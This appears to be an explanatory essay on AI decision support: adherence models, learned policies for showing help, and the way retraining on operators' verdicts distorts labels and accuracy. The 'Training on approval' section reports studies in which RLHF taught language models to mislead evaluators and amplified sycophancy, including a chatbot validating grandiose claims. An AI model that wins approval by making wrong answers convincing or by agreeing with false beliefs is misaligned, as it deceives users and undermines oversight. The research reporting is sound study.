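In one simulation, a physician repeatedly decides whether to give a patient a drug. The physician can observe the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth, all of which affect the outcome. The agent has a perfect model of how the treatment works but can observe only the hormone level, and it does no better than choosing at random. The physician does worse than random. Yet an agent that also learns what the physician is about to do, and then chooses the treatment itself, outperforms both.

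A simpler example shows how this is possible. Suppose a drug helps half of all patients and harms the other half, and only the physician can see which half a patient belongs to. The physician has misunderstood the drug and makes the wrong choice 80% of the time. An agent that can't tell the patients apart is right 50% of the time. If it asks what the physician intends and does the opposite, it is right 80% of the time. This works because the physician's choices, though usually wrong, depend on information that the agent can't get any other way.

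Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy using the operator's intention is never worse than the best policy without it. The intention adds nothing if it depends only on facts that the agent can also observe. The argument does not require a contrived case, such as a physician who reliably does worse than chance. It is consistent with the chest X-ray study by Alur and colleagues, in which physicians' judgements improved some of the algorithms' predictions.

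The car parts merchants had this kind of private information about new products. In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, merchants could pass on what they knew by adjusting the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, without overruling its final recommendation. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that this raised profitability by 4.9% on average compared with leaving everything to the software. The result does not directly compare adjustments with overrides, but it suggests that it matters where in the process the person's knowledge enters.

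Intentions can be hard to collect. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that people have little reason to state a preference, or even form one, if an algorithm will decide regardless. Their example, a back pain trial with 630 patients, did not record what the physicians would have recommended. They propose following the physician's choices until switching to the algorithm is expected to do better, and using the algorithm from then on. In theory, the best policy of this kind is at least as good as either the physician or the algorithm alone.

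Operators who make the final call have more reason to form an intention, so an agent could ask for their answer before advising them, though this order has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Operators change

The main weakness of these models is that they hold adherence fixed over time, although Chen and colleagues let it vary with the situation and the advice. Operators react to what they see. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, participants who received feedback listened far less to an adviser with a bad record than to one with a good record.

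An agent that averages over its whole history will be slow to detect such a change. If an operator followed 900 of the first 1,000 pieces of advice and then only 50 of the next 100, Faros and colleagues' rule would still estimate adherence at 86%. Counting only recent cases would reveal the change sooner, but the estimate would fluctuate more.

A cautious designer can plan for the worst case. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if adherence varies but never drops below a known floor, the advice that is best at that floor also gives the best guaranteed result. If the customs officer's adherence varies between 0.5 and 0.8, the agent should advise "clear now", which guarantees 0.6. Whenever adherence is 0.8, though, different advice would have yielded 0.76.

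A floor is less helpful when following advice lowers adherence. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) models patients who receive recommendations from a treatment platform. Each time a patient follows one, the effort temporarily raises a hidden state, x. The chance of following the next is e^(−λx), where λ sets how quickly adherence falls as x rises. A rested patient (x = 0) is certain to follow. If, for illustration, λ is 0.5 and following one demanding recommendation raises x to 1, the chance drops to 61% until the patient recovers.

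If operators tire of advice in a similar way, the exception for separate cases no longer holds. Two scans from different women become linked when a false alarm on one makes the radiologist less likely to act on an alert on the other. The agent might then do better to withhold a low-value proposal so that the radiologist is more likely to follow an important one later. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suspect that finding the best advice would be intractable for complex multi-step problems if advice and adherence kept changing each other. They also warn that an agent built on one theory of why people reject advice may go wrong if people reject it for another reason.

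## Learning which kind of help to show

Adherence models deal with what the agent should advise. A designer can also leave the agent's proposals unchanged and train a policy to choose how much of them the operator sees in each case. The exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues is the fullest test of this idea. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reported in 2026 that *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* had published the work. The journal version, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), adds some checks on the data.

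### The exercise task

One question concerned Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Participants chose between a set with pilates, tai chi and yoga and a set with running, dancing and rope skipping. The first set is right because pilates and yoga would help him become more flexible. The right answer to every question depended on one of four things: the person's goal, a medical condition, safety, or how intense the exercise should be.

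The researchers wrote the agent's proposals themselves. A correct proposal came with a reason that addressed the deciding point, for example that pilates supports flexibility. An incorrect one came with a reason that was true but irrelevant, for example that running makes the most of the intensity a person can manage.

In each of the 64 states, the policy could show nothing, the reason alone, the label with the reason, or a button that revealed both, for 256 combinations of state and help. A short questionnaire measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, and three opening questions tested their starting knowledge.

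### From 142 people to a policy

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded data, so the system does not have to experiment on operators while they work. Buçinca and colleagues collected the data from 142 people. Each person answered 24 questions with a kind of help chosen largely at random, and nine test questions without help. The kind of help stayed the same for four questions in a row on a topic, so that the next test could measure what people had learned from it.

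The researchers then used Q-learning, the method that Faros and colleagues adapted to allow for adherence. For every recorded answer, the ordinary version updates its estimate for help a in state s:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, α sets the size of the step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The researchers trained one policy with γ = 0, so that only the accuracy of the current answer mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Q for showing the label with the reason is 0.60 in some state and α is 0.1. If the participant answers correctly, the reward is 1 and Q rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. A wrong answer would lower it to 0.54. After many updates, Q settles near the share of people who answered correctly in that state with that help.

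A second policy aimed to improve learning. It used γ = 0.99 and a reward that counted only the later test answer on the same topic. If, again using invented numbers, Q is 8.0, the reward is 1 and the highest Q in the next state is 7.5, the bracket equals 1 + 0.99 × 7.5 − 8.0 = 0.425, and Q rises to about 8.04. Because the update includes the highest Q in the next state, help can raise its Q value by leaving the participant better prepared for later questions.

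The algorithm went through the data 200 times, taking smaller steps on each pass. The finished policy looks up the current state and shows the help with the highest Q-value. If the four Q-values are 0.62 for nothing, 0.70 for the reason, 0.78 for the label with the reason and 0.66 for the button, it shows the label with the reason.

The median combination in the table had only nine observations, and a success rate based on nine answers is typically off by about 15 percentage points. Many of the 64 individual choices may therefore be due to chance, but patterns that recur across many states are more trustworthy.

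When the agent was right, the accuracy policy most often showed the label with the reason. When the agent was wrong and the participant enjoyed effortful thinking, the policy showed nothing in 13 of 16 states. For the other participants, it chose the button about as often as it chose nothing. Those two choices were nearly the same for them because they pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for participants who enjoyed effortful thinking.

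### Two tests with new people

In the first experiment, 316 people answered 21 questions with help, and the agent was wrong on six. In the second, 964 people answered 15 questions, and the agent was wrong on four. The second experiment also tested a policy trained on an equal mix of accuracy and learning. In each pair of figures below, the first is for people who enjoy effortful thinking and the second is for the others.

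| Help | Exp. 1: with help | Exp. 1: later test, no help | Exp. 2: with help | Exp. 2: later test, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% / 70% | 61% / 56% | 75% / 77% | 63% / 62% |
| Learning policy | 66% / 68% | 61% / 66% | 67% / 68% | 60% / 62% |
| Mixed policy | – | – | 72% / 73% | 64% / 62% |
| Always label and reason | 67% / 65% | 63% / 64% | 69% / 67% | 63% / 58% |
| Always reason alone | – | – | 69% / 70% | 62% / 66% |
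| Random help | – | – | 68% / 68% | 65% / 62% |

The accuracy policy did better than always showing the label with the reason, for both kinds of people in both experiments. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking reached 75% with it, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the agent alone, which counts as complementarity. The others reached only 70%. In the second experiment, only the others clearly beat the agent, with 77% against its 73.3%. These leads over the agent are small. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006 for the 75%, but also a standard error of three points, nearly as large as the 3.6-point lead.

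Training the policy to help people learn worked only in part. In the first experiment, people who do not enjoy effortful thinking scored 66% on the later test with the learning policy and 56% with the accuracy policy. But they did about as well (64%) when they always saw the label and the reason, and the second experiment found no clear difference between the policies. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the second experiment gave people fewer chances to learn, because fewer questions came with help. They also suspect that people don't learn very well from any of the four kinds of help. If so, a better algorithm would not fix the problem, because it would still be choosing among the same four.

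People over-relied on the agent most when it gave a reason without a label, even though they still had to reach their own conclusion. When the agent was wrong in the first experiment, people who saw only its reason answered wrongly 72% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw the label and the reason and 58% for those given the button. These figures include mistakes that people would have made alone, and the policies had not assigned the help at random. In the second experiment, which compared randomly assigned groups, the same effect appeared only among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. These people also learned more from reasons alone, so they were probably paying attention and found the misleading reasons convincing. Praising one exercise is also close to recommending it, which may explain why reasons did more harm here than quotations did in the DeepMind study.

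### A policy that knew when the agent was wrong

The study's main limitation is that the policy received an unrealistic flag showing whether the agent was right. With only two sets of exercises, a system with this flag could switch to the other set whenever its proposal was wrong and score 100%. The comparison with the agent's 71.4% therefore favors the pair, because the policy had information that neither the agent nor the participant had.

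A real policy would have to rely on a warning signal, such as low confidence. To see how much this matters, take the agent's 71.4% and the 59% for people alone, and suppose that people with help get 90% of cases right when the proposal is right and 25% when it is wrong. (The last two figures are invented, and the example assumes that people alone do equally well on both kinds of case.)

| When the agent shows its proposal | Calculation | Accuracy |
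|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.714 × 0.90 + 0.286 × 0.25 | 71.4% |
| Only when it is right | 0.714 × 0.90 + 0.286 × 0.59 | 81.1% |
| Unless an imperfect signal warns against it | 0.714 × 0.8535 + 0.286 × 0.454 | 73.9% |

The imperfect signal flags 60% of the agent's errors but also 15% of its correct proposals. Where the agent is right, people therefore see the proposal 85% of the time and score 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.59 = 0.8535. Where it is wrong, they work alone 60% of the time and score 0.6 × 0.59 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.454. This signal adds 2.5 points, about a quarter of the 9.7 that a perfect one would add.

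With these numbers, withholding raises accuracy only if the signal's rate of catching errors is more than 2.3 times its false-alarm rate. A signal that caught 60% of errors with a 30% false-alarm rate would lower accuracy to 70.6%, so showing every proposal would be better. The benefit would also shrink if the cases that fool the agent were harder for people too.

### A rule for when to advise

Noti and Chen (2022) built a simpler system that had to work without access to the right answer. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, 1,096 online workers estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Each participant gave a first estimate for each of 50 defendants. After each estimate, a learned rule determined whether the participant would see an algorithm's estimate and be able to revise their own.

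The rule was an ordinary classifier, with no state transitions or cumulative rewards. Noti and Chen trained it on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment, labeling each one "advise" if the algorithm's estimate had been closer to what the defendant went on to do and "do not advise" otherwise. For a new case, its inputs were the description of the defendant, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first estimate.

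In the table, a rule's choice counts as correct if it showed the algorithm's estimate when that estimate was better than the participant's, or withheld it when it wasn't. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, and the linear score is 1 minus the error.

| Algorithm's estimate shown | Correct choices | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
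| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| By the learned rule | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| By a perfect rule | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on the quadratic measure and 0.60 on the linear one, so people with the learned rule beat it only on the linear score. The quadratic score is the better guide, because the linear score rewards exaggeration. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, answering 0% earns an average linear score of 0.70, while answering 30% earns 0.58.

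On the quadratic score, the learned rule achieved about a fifth of the improvement over constant advice that a perfect rule would have. When people's estimates above 30% were counted as high risk, false alarms fell from 38.0% with constant advice to 22.9% with the learned rule, but the share of actual violators rated low-risk rose from 41.8% to 51.4%, a trade-off a court might not want.

People also followed advice more when they got it less often. Participants who saw the algorithm's estimate every time adopted it exactly in 30.5% of the cases where it differed from their own. Participants advised by the learned rule, which gave advice on 37% of cases, adopted it 73.5% of the time. Better-chosen advice may explain some of that gap. But in the group that received advice at random, where no one's advice was better chosen than anyone else's, those who happened to get less of it also followed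 it more (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and suspect that people grow used to constant advice. A designer who measures adherence while advising on every case may therefore underestimate how often operators would follow rarer advice.

Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost never did either. Participants without advice answered zero 10.5% of the time, and those answers were more accurate than their average answer. Participants advised under the learned rule still gave answers of zero.

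### Learning about one operator at a time

Noti and Chen's rule treats everyone the same, apart from their first estimates. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Modiste, a tool that learns a separate policy for each person while they work. It uses a contextual bandit, a bandit algorithm that takes the case into account, to choose a form of support, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts. After each decision, Modiste updates its estimate of how often the person makes mistakes on similar cases with each form of support.

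Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator identifies 90% of birds alone and 75% with a language model's proposals, but solves 50% of maths problems alone and 80% with them. If the two tasks come up equally often, the operator gets 70% right with no help, 77.5% with help on both tasks, and 85% with help only on maths. An operator who did better with help on both tasks would do slightly worse under a personal policy than with constant help, because the bandit has to withhold help a few times before it learns that helping is better. Bhatt and colleagues likewise use simulations to examine which patterns of expertise make personal policies better than a single policy for everyone.

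The trials can do harm when mistakes are serious, so Buçinca and colleagues chose to learn from recorded data. The drawback is that two operators in the same state always get the same help, even if they respond to it differently. Personalising help also means keeping records of each operator's skill and motivation. Buçinca and colleagues warn that employers could use these records to discriminate, and argue that operators should decide what the system tracks.

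### When to look ahead

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that a contextual bandit takes the sequence of cases as given and optimizes only its performance on each one. It does not account for how its choice will affect later cases. Full reinforcement learning also plans for the states its choices lead to.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that decision support needs full reinforcement learning because help affects people's later behaviour. But their accuracy policy, which had the clearest success, was trained with γ = 0, so only immediate rewards counted. A contextual bandit could have learned the same thing. The mixed policy also used γ = 0. Only the learning policy was trained to take future rewards into account, and its results were the weakest. The study is good evidence for adapting help to the case and the person, but not for long-term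 planning.

A classifier or a bandit should be enough to choose which help to show if cases are separate, outcomes arrive quickly and the operator changes little. Planning ahead is worthwhile when the help shown now affects the operator's later skill or trust, or when one decision determines the next case. In the wildfire game in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025), for example, the agent that scored the moves had to plan, but a bandit was enough to decide how many moves to offer.

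Planning also needs more data. When the agent plans, each Q value depends on the values of later states, so an error in one spreads to the others. And the state has to record whatever carries over from case to case, such as the operator's skill, which is hard to measure while the operator is getting help.

### Accuracy now or skill later

In the first exercise experiment, people who do not enjoy effortful thinking scored two points lower under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy while they had help, and ten points higher once they worked alone. If those differences were real, the learning policy would be the better choice wherever such operators handled more than one case in six without help. But the second experiment did not repeat the ten-point gain, so this is only an illustration of how accuracy might be traded for skill.

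Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) show in theory why the two goals can conflict. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, an agent recommends medical tests to a doctor, who diagnoses the patient from the results and then learns the correct diagnosis. The doctor learns how much weight a test deserves only by seeing its results. If the agent always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures for suspected pneumonia, the doctor never learns what low blood oxygen means. This matters even when nobody measures oxygen, because an X-ray gives some indication of the likely oxygen level, and the doctor cannot make good use of that information.

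The paper's simplest case has two equally important tests, and the doctor can see only one per patient. Suppose both tests deserve a weight of 1, the doctor starts by giving both a weight of 0, and each look at a test halves the error in its weight. The correlation between the tests is 0.5, so the doctor estimates the missing result as half the visible one. The table shows the squared error caused by the doctor's wrong weights, calculated from the paper's model with these invented values.

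| Patient | Same test every time | Alternating tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that optimized only for the second patient's diagnosis would repeat the first test, because the doctor already knows something about it. Switching to the other test makes the second diagnosis worse and helps only from the fifth patient on. If the agent always repeats the first test, the error never drops below 0.25, because the doctor never learns the other test's weight.

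Whether to alternate depends on how much the future counts. If each patient counts δ times as much as the one before, alternating is better when the correlation between the tests is above

√((1 − δ) / (1 − δ/4))

At δ = 0.5 this threshold is 0.76, so the agent in the example should stick to one test. At δ = 0.99 it is 0.12, so the agent should alternate. If the tests are unrelated, the result of one gives no information about the other, so sticking to one test is always best.

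Guan and colleagues prove that, with more tests, the best policy varies its recommendations for a while and then settles on a fixed set. They also prove that using even the best fixed set from the start can do worse than this policy by an arbitrarily large factor, if the future counts for enough and the doctor starts with a badly wrong idea of one test. Finding the exact best plan becomes impractical as the number of tests grows, though shorter plans can come close.

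No doctors took part. The model assumes that doctors always learn the right diagnosis and estimate missing results perfectly, and that the agent knows how fast they learn. In simulations, errors of up to 50% in such assumptions reduced performance by less than 20%, so a designer may be able to work with rough estimates.

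## What the agent learns from the operator's decisions

Guan and colleagues assume in their model that doctors always learn the right diagnosis. In many real jobs, nobody learns the right answer, and the easiest substitute is the operator's final call, which the system records anyway. A developer can grade the agent against those calls, retrain it on them, or use them as its reward. In each case, an agent's error that the operator accepted counts as a success.

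The invented operator from the accuracy example shows how much this matters. The agent is right on 80 of 100 cases, and with its help the operator makes 82 correct calls:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | 76 | 14 |
| **Operator rejects** | 4 | 6 |

The agent and the operator agree on 90 of the 100 cases, so a developer who grades the agent against the final calls will report 90% accuracy when the true figure is 80%. The 14 errors that the operator accepted enter the training data as correct labels, and the four correct proposals that the operator rejected enter it as mistakes. Over-reliance raises the agent's measured accuracy. If the operator accepted every proposal, the agent would score 100% despite being wrong on 20 cases.

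### Where retraining settles

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyzes what happens when a company repeats this cycle. In its example, a healthcare company trains an agent on doctors' diagnoses, gives the agent to the doctors, and trains the next version on the diagnoses they make with its help. Checking every diagnosis would cost too much, so the company judges each version by how well it matches the doctors' diagnoses.

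The model needs only one curve, which gives the quality of the assisted decisions for each level of the agent's quality. If the new agent learns to copy those decisions perfectly, it is as good as they are, and the company can use the same curve to find the quality of the next round's decisions. The process stops at a stable point, where the assisted decisions are only as good as the agent's own classifications.

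Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quality of operators' assisted decisions is 0.45 plus half the agent's quality. An agent that starts at 0.60 leads to decisions of quality 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. The next agent learns from these decisions, so its quality is 0.75 and it leads to decisions of quality 0.825. Each round halves the distance to 0.90, where improvement stops because 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A second group of operators benefits less from the agent, and the quality of their decisions is 0.35 plus half the agent's quality.

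| Agent's quality | First curve, weak start | First curve, strong start | Second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| After one retraining | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| After two | 0.825 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| After three | 0.863 | 0.91 | 0.725 |
| Eventually | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

On the second curve, a good agent becomes mediocre. Even on the first curve, an agent gets worse if it starts above 0.90, as it might if its developer trained the first version on carefully verified labels.

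If quality means the share of correct labels, these curves follow from the rates at which operators correct and reject proposals. On the first curve, operators correct 45% of wrong proposals and reject 5% of right ones. On the second, they correct 35% and reject 15%. In general, if operators correct a share c of wrong proposals and reject a share j of right ones,

stable point = c / (c + j)

Operators also stop improving on the agent at this accuracy. In the knee MRI study, radiologists corrected 66% of wrong proposals and rejected 20% of right ones, so the stable point was about 77%. The agent was right 80% of the time, so retraining it on the radiologists' final calls would have made it slightly worse, assuming those rates stayed the same and the new agent copied the calls exactly.

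A curve can also have several stable points. Retraining might take every agent that starts below 0.70 to 0.60, and every agent that starts above 0.70 to 0.90. Two companies that launched at 0.69 and 0.71 would then end up at 0.60 and 0.90. Neither could tell which path it was on, because each measures only how well its agent matches its operators' decisions, and that match is perfect at both stable points.

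Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses the same kind of process for predictions in general. Suppose the new data consist of a fixed part plus β times the current prediction. If β is between −1 and 1, retraining settles at

fixed part / (1 − β)

With 0.45 and one half, this again gives 0.90. Hardt calls the fixed part the stable signal. When a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, the stable signal might be the video's quality, which affects viewers whatever the platform predicts. Hardt proves that even a weak stable signal can keep retraining on course when the agent's influence is strong, if the training also limits the size of the predictions.

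That is reassuring only if the stable signal is the truth. When the data are operators' decisions, the stable signal is the operators' own judgement, including any error they share. Suppose 50% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, pathologists working alone average 40%, and a new agent correctly estimates 50%. If the pathologists give its advice a weight of 0.5, their final estimates average 45%. The next agent learns 45%, the one after it 42.5%, and the series ends at 40%. A weight of 0.9 would slow the decline without changing where it ends. (These numbers are invented too.)

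### A test with knapsacks

To draw such a curve from data, Sühr and colleagues needed a task with a known best answer. They recruited 1,408 people, gave each of them ten puzzles, and analysed the results from 1,289. Each puzzle showed 18 items with weights and values, and the participant had three minutes to pack the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. The score was the value packed as a share of the best possible value.

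People without recommendations averaged 90.9% of the optimum. Others saw recommendations from one of six agents, whose own scores ranged from 72% to 92%. With the weakest agent, people scored 89.4%, far above the agent itself and slightly below people working alone, though the difference from people working alone could be chance. With the strongest agent, they scored 92.6%, which was not clearly better than the agent itself. Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate that, with retraining, performance would settle near 92% from any starting point in the range they tested.

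The estimated stable point is at the best agent tested, where the data end, so the true one could be somewhat higher. The researchers estimated it by joining six measured points with straight lines, without running the loop. They trained their agents on optimal solutions because training on people's answers would have required running experiments in sequence. People might have reacted differently to an agent that had learned their habitual mistakes.

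People also submitted some answers that were worse than the recommendation, although the screen showed the value of both. Always keeping the better of the two would have raised the whole curve. That comparison is easy in a knapsack problem because the value of each answer can be calculated, but there is no such score for someone classifying a mammogram.

Bonuses made no difference to average scores, which stayed between 88.6% and 90% whether or not participants could earn an extra 2, 10 or 20 pence for every percentage point above 70%. The researchers varied the bonus only for people who worked without recommendations, so the result does not directly show whether bonuses would make operators check an agent more carefully.

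### Labels that drift toward the agent's

Companies and researchers often speed up data labelling by having an agent suggest labels for people to review. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how this affects the labels, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, people read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

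Annotators averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions and followed them closely. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators couldn't see them and between 81% and 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented the labels.

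The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's labels that are in the answer key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the agent found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when its labels were graded against the unassisted labels, and 0.79 when they were graded against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the increase came entirely from the change in the human labels. On one theme, health education and support from community organisations, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

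The change also affected what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. Unassisted annotators found 4 quotes in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while annotators with suggestions found 19.

These themes are open to interpretation, and annotators working alone often disagreed, so GPT-4 may sometimes have helped people notice a theme they had missed. The experiment cannot establish which labels were better, but it shows that a score against labels made with the agent's help mostly reflects how closely people followed the agent.

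Having several people review each suggestion does not solve the problem. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they all saw the same suggestions. They also cite earlier research in which people made more random errors when working without suggestions, and more patterned errors when reviewing them. This matters for retraining because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, while an agent learns errors that follow a pattern.

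In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, as the effort rule would predict. A developer who asks for corrections to use in training may therefore get fewer errors reported. Bonuses for accuracy again had no consistent effect, this time with participants who saw suggestions.

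### Training on approval

Chatbot developers also use raters' judgements as a reward, through a reward model that predicts those judgements. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, training can raise approval by making wrong answers more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that training a model on human judgments can raise people's approval of its outputs without making those outputs much more accurate. The study used two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming. People judged whether each output was correct, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. After the models were trained, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but hardly any more of the programs were correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share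 of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The results on the passages were similar.

Carelessness does not explain this, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after training than before. The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

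Later work has found the same split between approval and quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the chatbot validate even users' grandiose claims. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a shopping task, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including unverified claims and weasel words.

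Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a slight bias among raters can grow into a strong one. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose that an untrained chatbot agrees with such a belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons (invented numbers). In the simplest version of their model, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by

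(0.55 / 0.45)^β

where β now measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. The odds start at 0.25. At β = 5 the chatbot agrees 41% of the time, at β = 10 it agrees 65% of the time, and at β = 20 it agrees 93% of the time. The raters' preference stays at 55% throughout.

To see how common such a bias is, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward but did not test this,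 and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

An agent that proposes labels could learn the same habit if it is rewarded whenever the operator accepts its proposal, because the easiest label to accept is the one the operator already has in mind. In the example at the start of this section, an agent that always proposed the operator's own answer would have every proposal accepted, but the operator's accuracy would fall from 82% to 75%, the same as without the agent.

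### Cases whose outcomes nobody sees

A developer who wants to use real outcomes instead of verdicts often has them for only some cases. A bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

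Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can go badly wrong when outcomes are seen only for approved cases. Put in terms of loans, their example has two types of applicant, A (90% of the total) and B (10%), and all of them would repay. The agent has one setting, and raising it makes the agent rate B as more likely to repay and A as less likely by the same amount. With complete data, the best setting is zero. But if the setting starts even slightly above zero, the bank lends only to B and sees every B repay, and retraining raises the setting to its maximum. Because no A ever gets a loan, the bank never collects the data that would correct the agent.

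A more flexible agent could rate A and B separately, but it would have no information about A and would still have no reason to revise its assessment.

In Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy, the developer states a range for the probability of repayment in each case without an outcome, then trains the model for roughly the least favourable value in that range. The possible error in each update then depends on the share of cases without outcomes multiplied by the average width of their ranges. If 40% of cases lack outcomes and each range is 0.5 wide, the product is 0.2, half of what it would be with no knowledge of those probabilities. In simulated lending, the method came close to retraining with every outcome known. However, somebody has to supply ranges that contain the true probabilities.

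The rejected alerts in the German screening programme leave the same gap. If the developer recorded every rejected alert as a false alarm, the next version would learn not to flag the tumours that radiologists tend to dismiss, which are the ones the alert is meant to catch. Leaving the rejected alerts out of the training data would avoid this error, but the agent would then learn nothing from them.

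In most experiments, the operator also has little chance to learn from these decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, and participants found out how their decisions turned out in only six. These experiments mostly resemble jobs in which operators never discover their mistakes, so they provide little evidence of how operators would improve if they did.

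Sometimes the decision also changes the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models that predict whether a patient will die. If a doctor withdraws treatment because of the prediction, the patient's death will make the prediction look correct. If a model instead predicts that a patient will return to hospital and extra care prevents it, a useful warning looks like an error. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines this problem in patients who are unconscious after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support from these patients, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with it.

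### Keeping some judgements independent

The easiest protection is to record the operator's answer before showing the agent's help, and to train on that answer. Unaided answers contain more errors, but fewer of them repeat the agent's mistakes. In the running example, the operator alone makes 25 errors per 100 cases and repeats about seven of the agent's 20 mistakes. With help, the operator makes 18 errors and repeats 14 of the agent's mistakes. Recording the unaided answer takes extra time, and operators who know that help is coming may put less effort into it.

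A developer can instead withhold the agent's help on a small random sample of cases. Schroeder and colleagues' control group worked like such a sample, and without it nobody would have known that GPT-4's score had risen only because the answer key had changed. The developer has to collect the sample alongside normal work, because operators also improve with practice, as DeepMind's rater study found. If the operator in the example worked without help on 500 of 10,000 cases, accuracy on those cases would be 75% instead of 82%, which would add about 35 errors.

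Neither method establishes the truth, because unassisted operators make mistakes too.

### What 200 audited cases can show

For an audit, experts determine the right label for a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposal or the operator's call. If the audit covers 200 cases from the running example, the expected result is:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
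| **Operator accepted** | 152 | 28 | 180 |
| **Operator rejected** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The records already showed that the operator agreed with the agent 90% of the time. The audit shows that the agent was right on 160 of 200 cases, or 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, which rules out an accuracy of 90%. Of the 180 proposals the operator accepted, 28, or about one in six, were wrong.

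The same audit is too small to show whether the operator improves on the agent's classifications. The operator was right on 164 cases and the agent on 160, a difference of two percentage points with a margin of error of more than four. An audit would need nearly 1,000 cases to shrink that margin to two points.

Auditing only the disagreements would take less work and still show whether the operator or the agent is more accurate, because the two score the same wherever they agree. But a hospital that did this would miss the 28 errors that both made. Duolingo's team avoided this problem by having people recheck some sentences where the language model agreed with the existing label.

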